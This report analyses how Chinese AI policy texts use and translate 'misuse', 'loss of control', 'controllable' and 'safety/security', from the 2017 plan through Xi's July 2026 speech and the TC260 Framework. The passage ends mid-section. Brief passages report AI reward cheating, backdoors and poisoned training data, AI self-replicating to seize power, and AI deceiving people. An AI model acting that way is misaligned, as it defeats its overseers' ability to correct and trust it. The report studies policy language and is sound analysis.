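# Misuse and loss of control in Chinese national AI policy: what the terms mean and how they are used

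## The Chinese terms and the documents that use them

Chinese officials and the experts who advise them warn of two dangers from artificial intelligence (AI), misuse and loss of control. Misuse (滥用, lànyòng) is the use of AI for harmful or unlawful ends. Loss of control (失控, shīkòng) means that an AI system no longer behaves as its makers intend, or that people can no longer supervise and correct it. Both are everyday Chinese words that predate AI, and they keep their broad meanings in AI policy. A reader who meets them only in English may mistake them for narrower technical terms.

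Much of the official vocabulary comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and a body under it, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). The CAC is the main regulator of online content and AI services. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. It began with online content and took on cybersecurity, data and algorithms between 2020 and 2022, according to a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy since 2017. TC260 drafts many of China's technical standards for AI. It also issued the AI Safety Governance Framework (the Framework), a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures, in September 2024 and a revised version 2.0 a year later. Both versions came with an official English translation, which shows how Chinese officials render their own terms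 in English.

### Misuse, mistaken use and malicious use

Four Chinese words for the bad use of AI differ in what they imply about the user's intent.

| Chinese | Literal sense | Usual English | Does the user mean harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 滥用 (lànyòng) | unrestrained use | misuse, abuse | Often, but the word leaves it open |
| 误用 (wùyòng) | mistaken use | misuse, mistaken use | No |
| 恶意使用 (èyì shǐyòng) | use with ill intent | malicious use | Yes |
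| 恶用 (èyòng) | a clipped form of the same | malicious use | Yes |

滥用 is a loose term for use that goes beyond proper bounds, whatever the user intended. The character 滥 suggests overflow, and the word appears in the ordinary phrases for drug abuse and abuse of office. The English word "misuse" is also loose, and it is used for 误用, an honest mistake, as well.

TC260's translators do not use "misuse" consistently. The chapter on risks in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) opens by listing "misuse, abuse, and malicious use" as separate items. A few pages later, "misuse" appears in the heading of an item on dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses. The text below attributes the danger to "improper use or abuse", so misuse there covers both. The item describes people without expert training designing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, or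 cyber weapons that search for flaws to exploit, and these harms look mostly deliberate. But the same document also attributes leaks to "improper usage" when office staff type confidential data into an AI service without intending harm.

Translators at Tsinghua University in Beijing prefer "misuse" for deliberate 滥用. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and colleagues, 2026) uses 滥用 as its main word for what terrorists, criminal gangs and other non-state actors might do with AI. Its publisher, the university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), lists the collection in English as *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors* (2026). A reader who compared that title with TC260's "abuse" could easily think the two bodies meant different things.

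Chinese authors also blur the line when writing in Chinese. Xiao Qian (肖茜), deputy director of CISS, writes in the same collection that companies should assess the risk of 滥用 before they release a model's weights, the trained numbers that anyone can then download and run. She wants this assessment to include tests for possible 误用 by non-expert users, but does not specify whether she means people who make mistakes or amateurs with bad intentions. Li Qiang (李强), a scholar of military law, stretches 滥用 to cover attacks on AI systems themselves, such as poisoned training data, stolen models and hidden back doors. For AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, he adds 奖励作弊, "reward cheating". English-speaking researchers normally use the equivalent term for a system that exploits flaws in its own measure of success, and they count this as a fault of the AI that can occur without any human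 wrongdoing.

The English word "misuse" in a translated Chinese text is weak evidence that the original refers to malicious use. The surrounding sentence is better evidence if it names an actor and a purpose. Whether the misuse is malicious hardly matters for some countermeasures. For example, TC260 advises providers to cut features that users might abuse, which also takes those features away from careful users.

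### Loss of control

失控 (loss of control) combines 失, to lose, with 控, to control. Chinese speakers use it for a skidding car or runaway prices. A CISS working group looked for a settled definition of the word in Chinese writing on AI and found none, so CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) starts from ordinary usage, in which 失控 is the opposite of 控制, control. It defines control as mastering a thing and keeping it within bounds, which requires assessing it accurately and being able to correct it along the way, and it treats anything short of that as loss of control. Control can fail because the thing stops working by the rules or as people wish, or because people lose the ability to operate and manage it. The definition CISS then proposes for AI covers both cases.

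TC260's 2024 Framework lists "loss of control" with degraded performance and interruption, as faults that improper use or an outside attack might cause in AI used for finance, energy or traffic. Loss of control in this sense doesn't require the AI to have aims of its own. The fear that AI might copy itself and try to seize power from humans has a separate entry, on AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future".

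失控 (loss of control) can also refer to things other than machines. Version 2.0 of the Framework has an item on the 失控 of knowledge and capabilities for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The item describes a kind of misuse, in which the knowledge spreads out of control and terrorists exploit it, so the words "loss of control" in the heading may mislead an English reader who takes them to mean an AI escaping human control.

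CISS prints passages from version 2.0 in Chinese and English, and the terms do not consistently match. The item on an AI that becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control has "loss of human control" in its English heading. The Chinese there is 脱离人类控制 (to break away from human control), which does not use the word 失控 (loss of control). Elsewhere, a sentence about threats to human survival contains 失控风险 (the risk of loss of control), but the English has "uncontrolled risks", which reads as if it means dangers that nobody has contained yet. Counting "loss of control" in the English text is therefore a poor way to find out how often 失控 appears in the Chinese, or what it refers to.

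### Four meanings of "controllable"

可控 (kěkòng), "controllable", is even vaguer. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, calls controllability a constant theme of Chinese AI policy. Her comments appear in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists on a speech that China's leader gave in July 2026. She adds that the term can refer to human control of the technology, but also to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

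CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), from a government research academy for information technology, quotes the aim of the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi Jinping put forward in October 2023. The aim is to keep raising the 安全 (safety or security), reliability, controllability and fairness of AI, but this wording does not specify who is to control what.

Human control of an AI system is the meaning closest to the foreign debate on AI safety. The official phrase, from version 2.0 of the Framework, is "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) treats "controllability" and "human control" as the same thing. Under its definition, people must be able to direct, supervise, evaluate, suspend or terminate what an AI system does, and a human must bear the final responsibility. The working group behind that definition included scholars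 from military universities, and much of its list concerns weapons and command.

Applied to content, "controllability" means control over what a model writes. A model controlled in this sense could still be hard to shut down. Version 2.0 uses the term for generated content (生成内容的可控性) in a passage on guardrails, the filters that check what users type in and what the model puts out. The phrase is political only because of its setting. Sheehan and Singer judge that control over politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far. One of these rules, in force since March 2022, requires recommendation algorithms to select content that promotes "positive energy" and socialist values, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

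In cybersecurity, the usual phrase is 安全可控 ("secure and controllable"). A system is controllable in this sense if its owner can keep outsiders from breaking in, altering it or taking it over. TC260 tells developers to guard a running model against interference and tampering, which is the same kind of protection, though it does not use the phrase there.

The set phrase 自主可控 (zìzhǔ kěkòng), "self-reliant and controllable", refers to independence from foreign suppliers. A chip meets this description if no foreign government can cut China off from it, regardless of how the AI running on it behaves. TC260's 2024 Framework raises the same concern, warning that other countries' export restrictions could disrupt the supply of chips, software and tools. It lists this among AI's inherent safety risks, two entries below back doors. 自主 can also mean "autonomous", as it does in the Chinese name for lethal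 autonomous weapons (致命性自主武器系统), so translating 自主可控 as "autonomous and controllable" makes a remark about supply chains read like one about machines that act alone.

### One word for safety and security

In English, safety is chiefly protection from accidents and malfunctions, while security is chiefly protection from enemies. Chinese uses 安全 (ānquán) for both. Translators have to choose one, and even within TC260 the choice has varied. TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), published in February, translates 安全 as "security", but that September the committee called its catalogue of risks a "Safety" framework. China Daily (2024), an English-language state newspaper, reported it as a framework on "artificial intelligence security". Jiang's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (2025), in the same newspaper, used the "Safety" title for version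 2.0, but the page linked to a story on a "security governance framework".

Translators often choose by habit, writing "security" for 安全 after 网络 (network) or 数据 (data). CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) compares 人工智能安全 with the older fields of 网络安全 and 数据安全. A translator would readily write "cybersecurity" and "data security" for the older fields, but would hesitate between "safety" and "security" for the AI term.

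The lack of a second word causes difficulty when a Chinese author needs to distinguish safety from security. In the collection by 鲁 and colleagues, Xiao reports that Britain has renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but she gives both names as 人工智能安全研究所, and only the English in brackets shows the change. For "AI security" she uses 安全化, which normally means "securitisation", the treatment of a subject as a matter of national security. This is hardly a neutral translation, though it suits her argument that the shift makes international cooperation harder.

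The breadth of 安全 also lets officials include very different concerns under it. In one sentence on AI-generated content, TC260 mentions the safety of citizens' lives and property, national security and "ideological security". Slow progress can count as a threat, too. The Carnegie Endowment cites an analysis by Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, titled "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", phrasing common in Communist Party circles. A Chinese official who promises more attention to AI 安全 may mean any of these, and several have little to do with what a foreign researcher calls AI safety.

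### Which documents carry authority

The table ranks the kinds of text by political authority. A statute legally outranks a speech or a plan, but ministries and legislators take direction from the Party leadership, and the wording of a speech often appears later in lower-ranked texts.

| Kind of text | Who issues it | Does it bind? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches and Party decisions | Xi Jinping and other leaders; the Party's central bodies | No legal force, but officials and Party members must follow them | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference, July 2026 |
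| State Council plans and opinions | The State Council, China's cabinet | They direct ministries and local governments, not companies | AI development plan, 2017 |
| Laws | The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee | Yes, everyone | Cybersecurity Law |
| Departmental rules | The CAC, often together with ministries | Yes, the companies and people they cover | Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 |
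| Mandatory national standards (GB) | State standards authorities; TC260 drafts many of those on AI | Yes | Labels for AI-generated content |
| Recommended national standards (GB/T) | The same | No, unless a law or contract requires them | AI terminology, GB/T 41867-2022 |
| TC260 technical documents | TC260 or its secretariat | No | The Framework |
| Scholars' papers | Universities and research institutes | No | The CISS glossaries |

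A leader's speech is good evidence that the leadership has adopted a term, but weak evidence of what it means by the term. Until recently, outsiders often could not even read the full remarks. Arcesati notes in DigiChina that Xi's most substantive remarks on AI came in closed study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, and reached the public only as summaries. His July 2026 speech was public and mentioned loss of control. Even so, she finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry in the way foreign researchers do about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, observes in the same forum that companies interpret officials' careful phrases as guidance and may gain by following it. A vague phrase can therefore change how companies behave before any agency defines it.

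Plans set out priorities and assign responsibilities. The Carnegie Endowment reports that after the State Council issued its 2017 plan, the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the work while provinces and cities wrote their own AI strategies and offered subsidies. The State Council's August 2025 opinions on "AI+", a campaign to spread AI through the whole economy, are the same kind of document. If such a document warns against misuse, ministries are expected to pay attention, but a company that ignores the warning has not yet broken any law.

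The binding texts set out what companies must do. China put off a comprehensive AI law after ChatGPT appeared and built on its existing rules step by step, so much of the detail is in departmental rules. A draft is weak evidence of what the final rule will require. In April 2023 the CAC proposed that developers of generative AI ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, which the Carnegie Endowment calls effectively impossible. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version in July was softer. Even a final rule may be too vague to enforce, as the same Carnegie history finds of the duty to "actively transmit positive energy". The order of a rule's signatories reflects their influence. The state's economic planning agency signed the 2023 measures second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies.

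Standards turn broad duties into procedures and definitions. The T in GB/T stands for 推荐 ("recommended"), which marks a standard as advice rather than a legal requirement.

TC260's technical documents are the hardest to classify. In *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide issued for comment, the committee's secretariat describes its practice guides as "standards-related technical documents" (标准相关技术文件) that offer guidance. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and research centres of several ministries helped draft it. Such documents are not formally binding, but companies have reason to follow some of them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, TC260's detailed requirements for generative AI gave developers a clearer, though still burdensome, way to comply with the 2023 rules.

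The Framework belongs to this class, although Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, published in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, makes it sound weightier by crediting version 2.0 to "the Chinese government". Sheehan and Singer say that it is not a binding regulatory document, but they also show that it matters because TC260 develops standards from it. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, likewise expects new national and sector standards to grow out of the grading scheme, in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle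 Emerging AI Risks*, the yearly updates let the CAC keep its influence without new binding law. If a risk appears in the Framework, then, experts close to the regulator take it seriously and may write it into a standard, but nobody has to act on it before they do.

Scholars have no authority to define terms for the state, though officials sometimes listen to them. The Carnegie Endowment finds many scholars' suggestions in the final generative AI measures of 2023, whereas Geopolitechs, writing about version 2.0, thinks that much of the academic debate now has limited influence on policy. They can both be right, because the CAC was considering a draft in 2023 and has been in no hurry to issue new binding rules since. A paper from Tsinghua is good evidence of how informed Chinese readers understand 滥用 or 失控, but it cannot establish what a ministry meant by either word.

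## Leaders' speeches, national plans and diplomatic initiatives

China's leaders have asked for "controllable" AI since 2017. They began to mention misuse later, mainly in diplomatic texts. Xi Jinping's first known public remark specifically about losing control of AI came in a speech in July 2026. Most of the other safety phrases in that speech were already years old.

### The 2017 plan and the 2018 study session

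The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, 2017) set out to make China a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also listed problems AI might cause, including changes in employment, invasions of privacy and challenges to international norms, and asked officials to ensure 安全、可靠、可控发展 ("safe, reliable and controllable development"). "Controllable" here describes the development of the technology and its industry. By the Politburo's 2018 session on AI, the requirement was that AI itself be controllable, though this may only be a shortening of the earlier phrase.

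The plan applies the term 滥用 (misuse) to data. The State Council wanted heavier penalties for people who misuse data, invade privacy or violate morality. The term 失控 (loss of control) does not appear. The closest phrase is 机器人异化 ("robot alienation"), which the State Council listed among the problems that countries should study together. 异化 is the standard Chinese translation of Marx's "alienation", in which something people have made comes to confront them as a foreign power, so the phrase may hint at machines that turn on their makers. The plan does not define it, and the State Council gave priority to other concerns. Officials were to watch the effect on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

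This is unsurprising for 2017. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese leaders then understood AI mainly through particular applications, such as computer vision for surveillance, speech recognition and industrial automation. Such programs can fail or be misused, but it is hard to imagine a face-recognition system escaping its operators' control.

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018. At these sessions, an outside expert lectures the leadership and Xi then gives a speech, which the state news agency Xinhua summarises. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the summary, Xi asks officials to analyse and prevent potential risks, protect the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". He also wants the core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands", which refers to reliance on foreign suppliers.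 The summary mentions neither misuse nor loss of control.

The expert committee set up to help carry out the 2017 plan was more precise about misuse. Its eight governance principles, *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019), include the phrase 避免误用，禁止滥用、恶用 ("avoid mistaken use, prohibit misuse and malicious use"). The verbs differ because deliberate harm can be forbidden, but people can only try to avoid mistakes. In 2026, Xi used 滥用 (misuse) and 恶用 (malicious use) as a pair, without 误用 (mistaken use).

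### Warnings to foreign audiences, 2023 to 2025

Chinese diplomats spoke about human control earlier and more vividly than the planners did. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". He wanted governments to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people can "press the stop button at critical moments". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes these remarks. It is a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. Zhang was describing loss of control in substance, since people only need a stop button for a machine that might not stop by itself. But he also spoke of killing by autonomous machines, so he was partly referring to human control of weapons.

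Xi put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative that October, and two of its phrases reappear in his 2026 speech. One passage calls on countries to prevent the 滥用恶用 ("misuse and malicious use" in the official English) of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal gangs. Another makes developers responsible for keeping AI 始终处于人类控制之下 (always under human control) and for making their systems easier to explain and predict. The Initiative therefore covers both misuse and loss of control and, unusually for a text of this rank, specifies whose misuse is meant. It also includes the familiar aim of making AI more controllable. MIRI notes that in the Initiative China also wants to use AI to prevent AI risks and supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

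In its later diplomacy, China made one concrete promise about human control when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The agreement limits which decisions people may hand to a machine, and that limit would make sense even if AI always behaved as expected.

Other speakers worried more about rivalry between states. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared "reckless competition among countries" in AI to a "gray rhino", a large, visible danger that people ignore. He wanted robust rules, agreed within the UN, so that AI would become Ali Baba's treasure cave rather than Pandora's box. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang (not the military law scholar of the same name) called for a global AI governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible".

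The Foreign Ministry released its Global AI Governance Action Plan alongside Li's speech. The plan calls for a "widely recognized safety governance framework", risk testing, and ways to trace AI services so as to prevent 误用滥用, officially translated as "misuse and abuse". In 2023, 滥用 had been translated as "misuse". Two years later it was translated as "abuse", and "misuse" was used instead for 误用, which means using something wrongly by mistake.

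### Party and State Council texts, 2024 and 2025

In domestic documents, the leadership wrote about supervising AI before it wrote about particular dangers. The Party's July 2024 decision on reform includes the line 建立人工智能安全监管制度, officially translated as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". It appears in a passage on public safety that also covers food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. This placement suggests that the leaders had begun to treat AI as a source of accidents and emergencies. The line doesn't mention misuse, controllability or loss of control, or specify what supervisors should look for.

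In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018, according to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the Chinese summary alongside an English translation. Xi said that AI brings China unprecedented opportunities and risks. He called for laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards, and for a system of 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应 (technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response). The purpose was again to keep AI 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable and controllable).

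The word 可控 (controllable) appears twice in that summary, in different senses. A few paragraphs before the passage on risk, Xi asks for a 自主可控 (self-reliant and controllable) base of chips and software. CSIS translates the phrase as "autonomous, controllable", which is misleading. Neither 滥用 (misuse) nor 失控 (loss of control) appears in the summary.

The State Council's August 2025 opinions on "AI+" are somewhat more specific. They repeat the formula of monitoring, warning and emergency response, and also tell officials to guard against the risks of 黑箱 (black boxes, models whose workings nobody can inspect), 幻觉 (hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic discrimination. All three are defects of the system that can do harm without any misuse. Companies also meet such defects when they put chatbots into hospitals or banks, the kind of use the campaign was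 meant to encourage.

In its October 2025 recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), the Party returned to general language. It called for better laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards to govern AI, in almost the same words Xi had used in April. The sentence on governing AI does not mention misuse or loss of control. At the same meeting, the Party named the technologies that should become new sources of growth in the period, including quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and 具身智能 ("embodied intelligence"), which is AI that works through robots and other physical machines.

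### The January 2026 study session

On 30 January 2026 the Politburo held a study session on these "future industries" (未来产业), with Yu Xiaohui of CAICT as the lecturer. According to Xinhua's summary, printed in Chinese and English in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi asked officials to balance development and security and to "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险). A reader of this summary alone would have concluded that he had no particular risks in mind.

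The Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published the full speech four months later as *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026). *Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries* (Li, 2026), an article by the industry minister, Li Lecheng, gives the publication date as 1 June. Where the summary had "related risks", the full Chinese text has 前瞻应对技术失控、伦理失范、数据滥用等新型风险 (look ahead and deal with new kinds of risk such as technology slipping out of control, the breakdown of ethical norms and the misuse of data).

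That phrase contains both of the words this report follows, but applies them to technology and data rather than to AI specifically. 失控 describes 技术, technology in general, and Xi had just been speaking about hydrogen, fusion and sixth-generation mobile networks as well as robots. A leak from a biology laboratory or a failed reactor would count as 技术失控. 滥用 refers to the misuse of data, as it did in the 2017 plan. The phrase consists of three four-character expressions, a pattern Chinese speechwriters like, so each word may have been chosen partly for rhythm.

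Xi may have used 失控 at earlier closed study sessions, even years ago, and Xinhua's editors may have left it out of the summaries. The 2018 and April 2025 summaries lack the word, but so did the first summary of the January session. The Qiushi text may also include some wording that the Politburo did not hear in January, because the journal had four months to edit it before printing.

### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

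Xi's public tone on AI had begun to change shortly before he went to Shanghai. On 8 July, he told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, interprets this in *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) as a shift from the view that AI "might go wrong" to the view that it "is going wrong".

Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) made four proposals, on innovation, risk, culture and global governance. The official text is bilingual, so readers can compare his main Chinese phrases on safety with the government's English version.

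| Chinese | Closer to the literal sense | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 内生和衍生风险 | risks that arise within AI, and risks that derive from it | inherent and secondary risks |
| 筑牢安全底线 | build a firm floor of safety or security | strengthen the line of security |
| 防范滥用恶用 | guard against misuse and malicious use | prevent abuses and malicious use |
| 始终处于人类控制之下 | always under human control | always under human control |
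| 发展和安全并重 | give development and safety equal weight | great emphasis on safety and security in AI development |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | safe or secure, reliable, controllable | safe, secure and controllable |
| 监管治理的尺度越要精准把握 | the more exactly we must judge how far to regulate | make its oversight and governance precise and effective |
| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | the more promptly we must improve measures against loss of control | constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control |

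The phrase 安全、可靠、可控 loses the most in translation. The translators reasonably split 安全 into "safe" and "secure", but kept the list at three items by dropping 可靠, "reliable", the adjective that bears most directly on malfunction. A reliable system does what people expect of it, and one that stops doing so is out of control in one of the two senses that CISS, the Tsinghua security centre, gives the term.

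Two other changes make the English speech emphasise safety more than the Chinese one does. 并重 means that two things carry equal weight, and officials have for years used the formula to say that safety must not crowd out growth. The English presents development only as the setting in which China emphasises safety. 尺度 is a measure or yardstick, and to grasp it exactly is to regulate neither too little nor too much. The English phrase "precise and effective" oversight omits the warning against regulating too much. These changes may not be deliberate, but quoting the English as evidence of Chinese caution misses the balance in the Chinese version.

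Xi's second proposal, on risk, calls for building a system of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response, strengthening the safety baseline, guarding against misuse and malicious use (防范滥用恶用), and ensuring that AI stays under human control (始终处于人类控制之下). The Chinese lists these as parallel instructions, but the English puts "in order to" after the first, which makes human control the purpose of the laws and monitoring. Both versions make countries responsible, whereas the 2023 Initiative made developers responsible for human control. Xi doesn't name anyone who might misuse AI.

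失控 ("loss of control") appears only near the end of the speech, in a sentence that repeats 越 ("the more"). Xi tells the conference that the faster AI advances, the more correctly countries must set its direction, the more precisely they must judge how far to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control. 失控 has no grammatical subject here, so it could refer to a model that resists correction, an accident in a power grid, or AI as a whole developing faster than institutions can supervise it. The emphasis on speed fits the last reading best, though it doesn't exclude the others.

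The conference also produced a Chair's Statement, which the People's Daily printed beside the speech on 18 July. It repeats Xi's line on misuse and human control, and adds some detail. It names terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal gangs as those who might misuse AI, using the wording of the 2023 Initiative. It says leading AI companies should develop their models prudently and fit them with "necessary guardrails" (必要护栏), because advances at the frontier threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. For AI agents, it calls for clear limits on their decisions and actions, and for records of their behaviour. This is closer to a practical programme for keeping AI under control than anything in the speech, but the statement does not use the word 失控 (loss of control).

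The warning is also missing from the government's English summary for foreign readers. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) keeps "abuses and malicious use" and "always under human control", but omits the whole paragraph between Xi's pledges to developing countries and his closing offer of cooperation. The Chinese news report omits it too. The paragraph also included a classical quotation, so the editors were probably shortening the end of the speech rather than suppressing a warning, but they evidently did not regard the sentence on 失控 (loss of control) as news. A foreign government that relied on the summary would not have known that Xi had used the term.

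### What the speech signals

In DigiChina's forum on the speech, Arcesati calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control risks specific to AI, and she takes the term to mean AI systems running into trouble. She doubts that the speech reflects concern with alignment, but sees one possible sign of it in the distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks. If some risks arise inside the system, Xi might be thinking of flaws in the design of models or of AI that behaves unpredictably.

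This is weak evidence, because the distinction comes from TC260's Framework, whose 2024 version classed even a foreign cut-off of chip supplies as an inherent risk. An official can worry about inherent risk in that sense without considering whether a model is aligned with its developers' aims.

Xi did say he wants countries to 用全人类共同价值塑造人工智能的价值观, "shape the values of AI with humanity's common values". The sentence is part of his third proposal, on protecting the diversity of civilisations, and appears alongside sentences about cultural exchange. The worry there seems to be that foreign models will carry foreign values into other countries. Out of context, the sentence could pass for a definition of alignment, but none of the forum's contributors discusses it as a safety matter.

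To interpret the speech, Arcesati draws on an essay published just before it in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. She doesn't give the title, but it is probably Wen Ping (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever be people's tool"), from that year's fourteenth issue. That essay is dated 15 July, two days before the speech, which matches the timing she gives. Wen Ping is a pen name used for commentaries. On her reading, the essay points to a broad idea of human control, which includes people's ability to judge for themselves and to keep power in their own hands as machines take over more of the thinking. A society could lose control in this sense even if all its AI systems worked as designed. Xi's phrase in Shanghai, that AI should be humanity's "trusted tool" (可信工具), fits this reading well.

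Later Party coverage is similar. In a 22 July interview about Xi's question of how people should live with machines that have begun to think, Zhu Konglin said that AI must always serve people and never dominate them (People's Daily, 2026). He acknowledged that models now produce output whose logic people cannot fully predict, which is close to the technical worry. But he added that AI is neither good nor bad in itself and that the risk comes from how people and AI interact. China Media Project (2026), which studies the Chinese press, describes two later Party articles that promise "beneficial, safe and equitable" (有益、安全、公平) AI development. That formula dates from the April 2025 study session and is meant to reassure. The project paraphrases the first article as saying that the technology will not harm Chinese readers because the leadership will make sure of it.

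Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, focuses more on where Xi raised risk in his remarks than on what 失控 means. She observes in the same forum that safety used to come at the end of leaders' remarks or in a catch-all sentence with other matters. The texts support this, with risk coming near the end of the 2018 summary, in the second-to-last paragraph in April 2025, and in the last of Xi's five points in January 2026. In Shanghai it was the second of four points. The setting may partly explain the more prominent placement, since risk is a natural topic for a conference on global governance. But Lu counts the 8 July speech, which was to a domestic audience of scientists, as part of the same shift.

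Lu calls the change "subtle but meaningful" and attributes it to the progress of Chinese models. When the models lagged, officials thought the dangers of the most capable systems were remote and regulated applications instead. Now that the models are near the frontier, a government that wants to lead on AI worldwide must show that it shares the fears of other countries and of the more than 200 researchers and former heads of state who signed a call for international "red lines" in 2025. Lu leaves open whether the new posture is sincere and notes that China still makes only modest demands on the underlying models.

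Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects those demands to grow. Citing Xi's call for new laws, technical monitoring and emergency response, she predicts more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may release. She may be right, but Xi had asked for the same laws and the same system of monitoring, warning and response fifteen months earlier, in April 2025. His repeated call shows persistent concern more than new alarm, so it is weaker evidence for her forecast than it looks.

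The Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy gives her view better support. It finds that China's leaders loosen control when they feel technologically behind and tighten it when they feel strong. By that pattern, China should be regulating more strictly when it is near the frontier. But according to the same history, the leadership's confidence in China's technology has coincided with a weak economy since 2025, and in the past a weak economy pushed policy towards growth. Xi's remarks in Shanghai are also mixed evidence. He praised open-source AI, and he wanted China's AI to run both fast and steadily, like a fine horse.

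MIRI draws the most hopeful conclusion, that China is willing to coordinate with other countries on the dangers of AI. Its memo reports that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control", which is more definite than what he said. The memo supports this with his sentence on loss of control, but leaves out the middle, where he speaks of the direction of AI and the precision of oversight, so loss of control seems to be the sentence's only subject. MIRI also quotes the second proposal's lines on misuse and human control, but stops before the next sentence, in which Xi asks countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Chinese officials regularly make that complaint about American export controls, and they treat coordination on safety and an end to such restrictions as parts of the same request.

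Zhang, Ding, Li and Xi all offered talks on AI between 2023 and 2026, always with the UN at the centre. In May 2026 the Chinese and American heads of state agreed to open a government dialogue on AI, according to CISS. None of the officials quoted in the memo offers to limit China's own most capable models. The memo's strongest statements, about deception and human extinction, come from scientists such as Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng, who do not set government policy.

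The commitments that accompanied the speech were about development. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, cooperation centres with six regional and international groupings, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. During the conference, governments also signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The new organization is meant to help countries of the Global South build and govern AI and close the gap with richer countries. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, sees the same appeal to developing countries in two documents Chinese agencies issued around the conference. The state planning commission promised scientific "public goods" for the Global South, and the CAC, in an initiative on governing AI agents, devoted a section to respect for "diverse governance models".

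## The AI Safety Governance Framework and its risk categories

TC260 has issued a version of the Framework every September since 2024. The Framework is the source of Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks". The danger of people learning to make weapons of mass destruction with a model's help was called misuse in version 1.0 and loss of control in version 2.0.

### Authors and legal force

TC260 led the drafting of version 1.0 and gathered comments from the AI industry, according to Geopolitechs. CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response centre, organised the work on version 2.0. The acknowledgements list Alibaba and Huawei alongside universities, laboratories and technical institutes close to the government, according to Sheehan and Singer. For version 3.0, TC260 brought together the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology centre and various companies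 and institutes, according to Xinhua's reprint of the CAC's announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary published by the South Korean news site OhmyNews, puts the number of organisations at 26.

All three versions of the framework are non-binding. Mark (2024), in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, called the first "non-binding yet helpful guidance". An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes version 3.0 to "the Chinese government", but only TC260's name appears on the cover of the committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

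### The risk tree in version 1.0

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) sorts 26 risks into inherent risks (内生风险), which lie in the models, data and equipment, and application risks, which arise when people use AI. The table lists the entries in short form, and its last column marks the words for misuse, malice and loss of control in TC260's official English.

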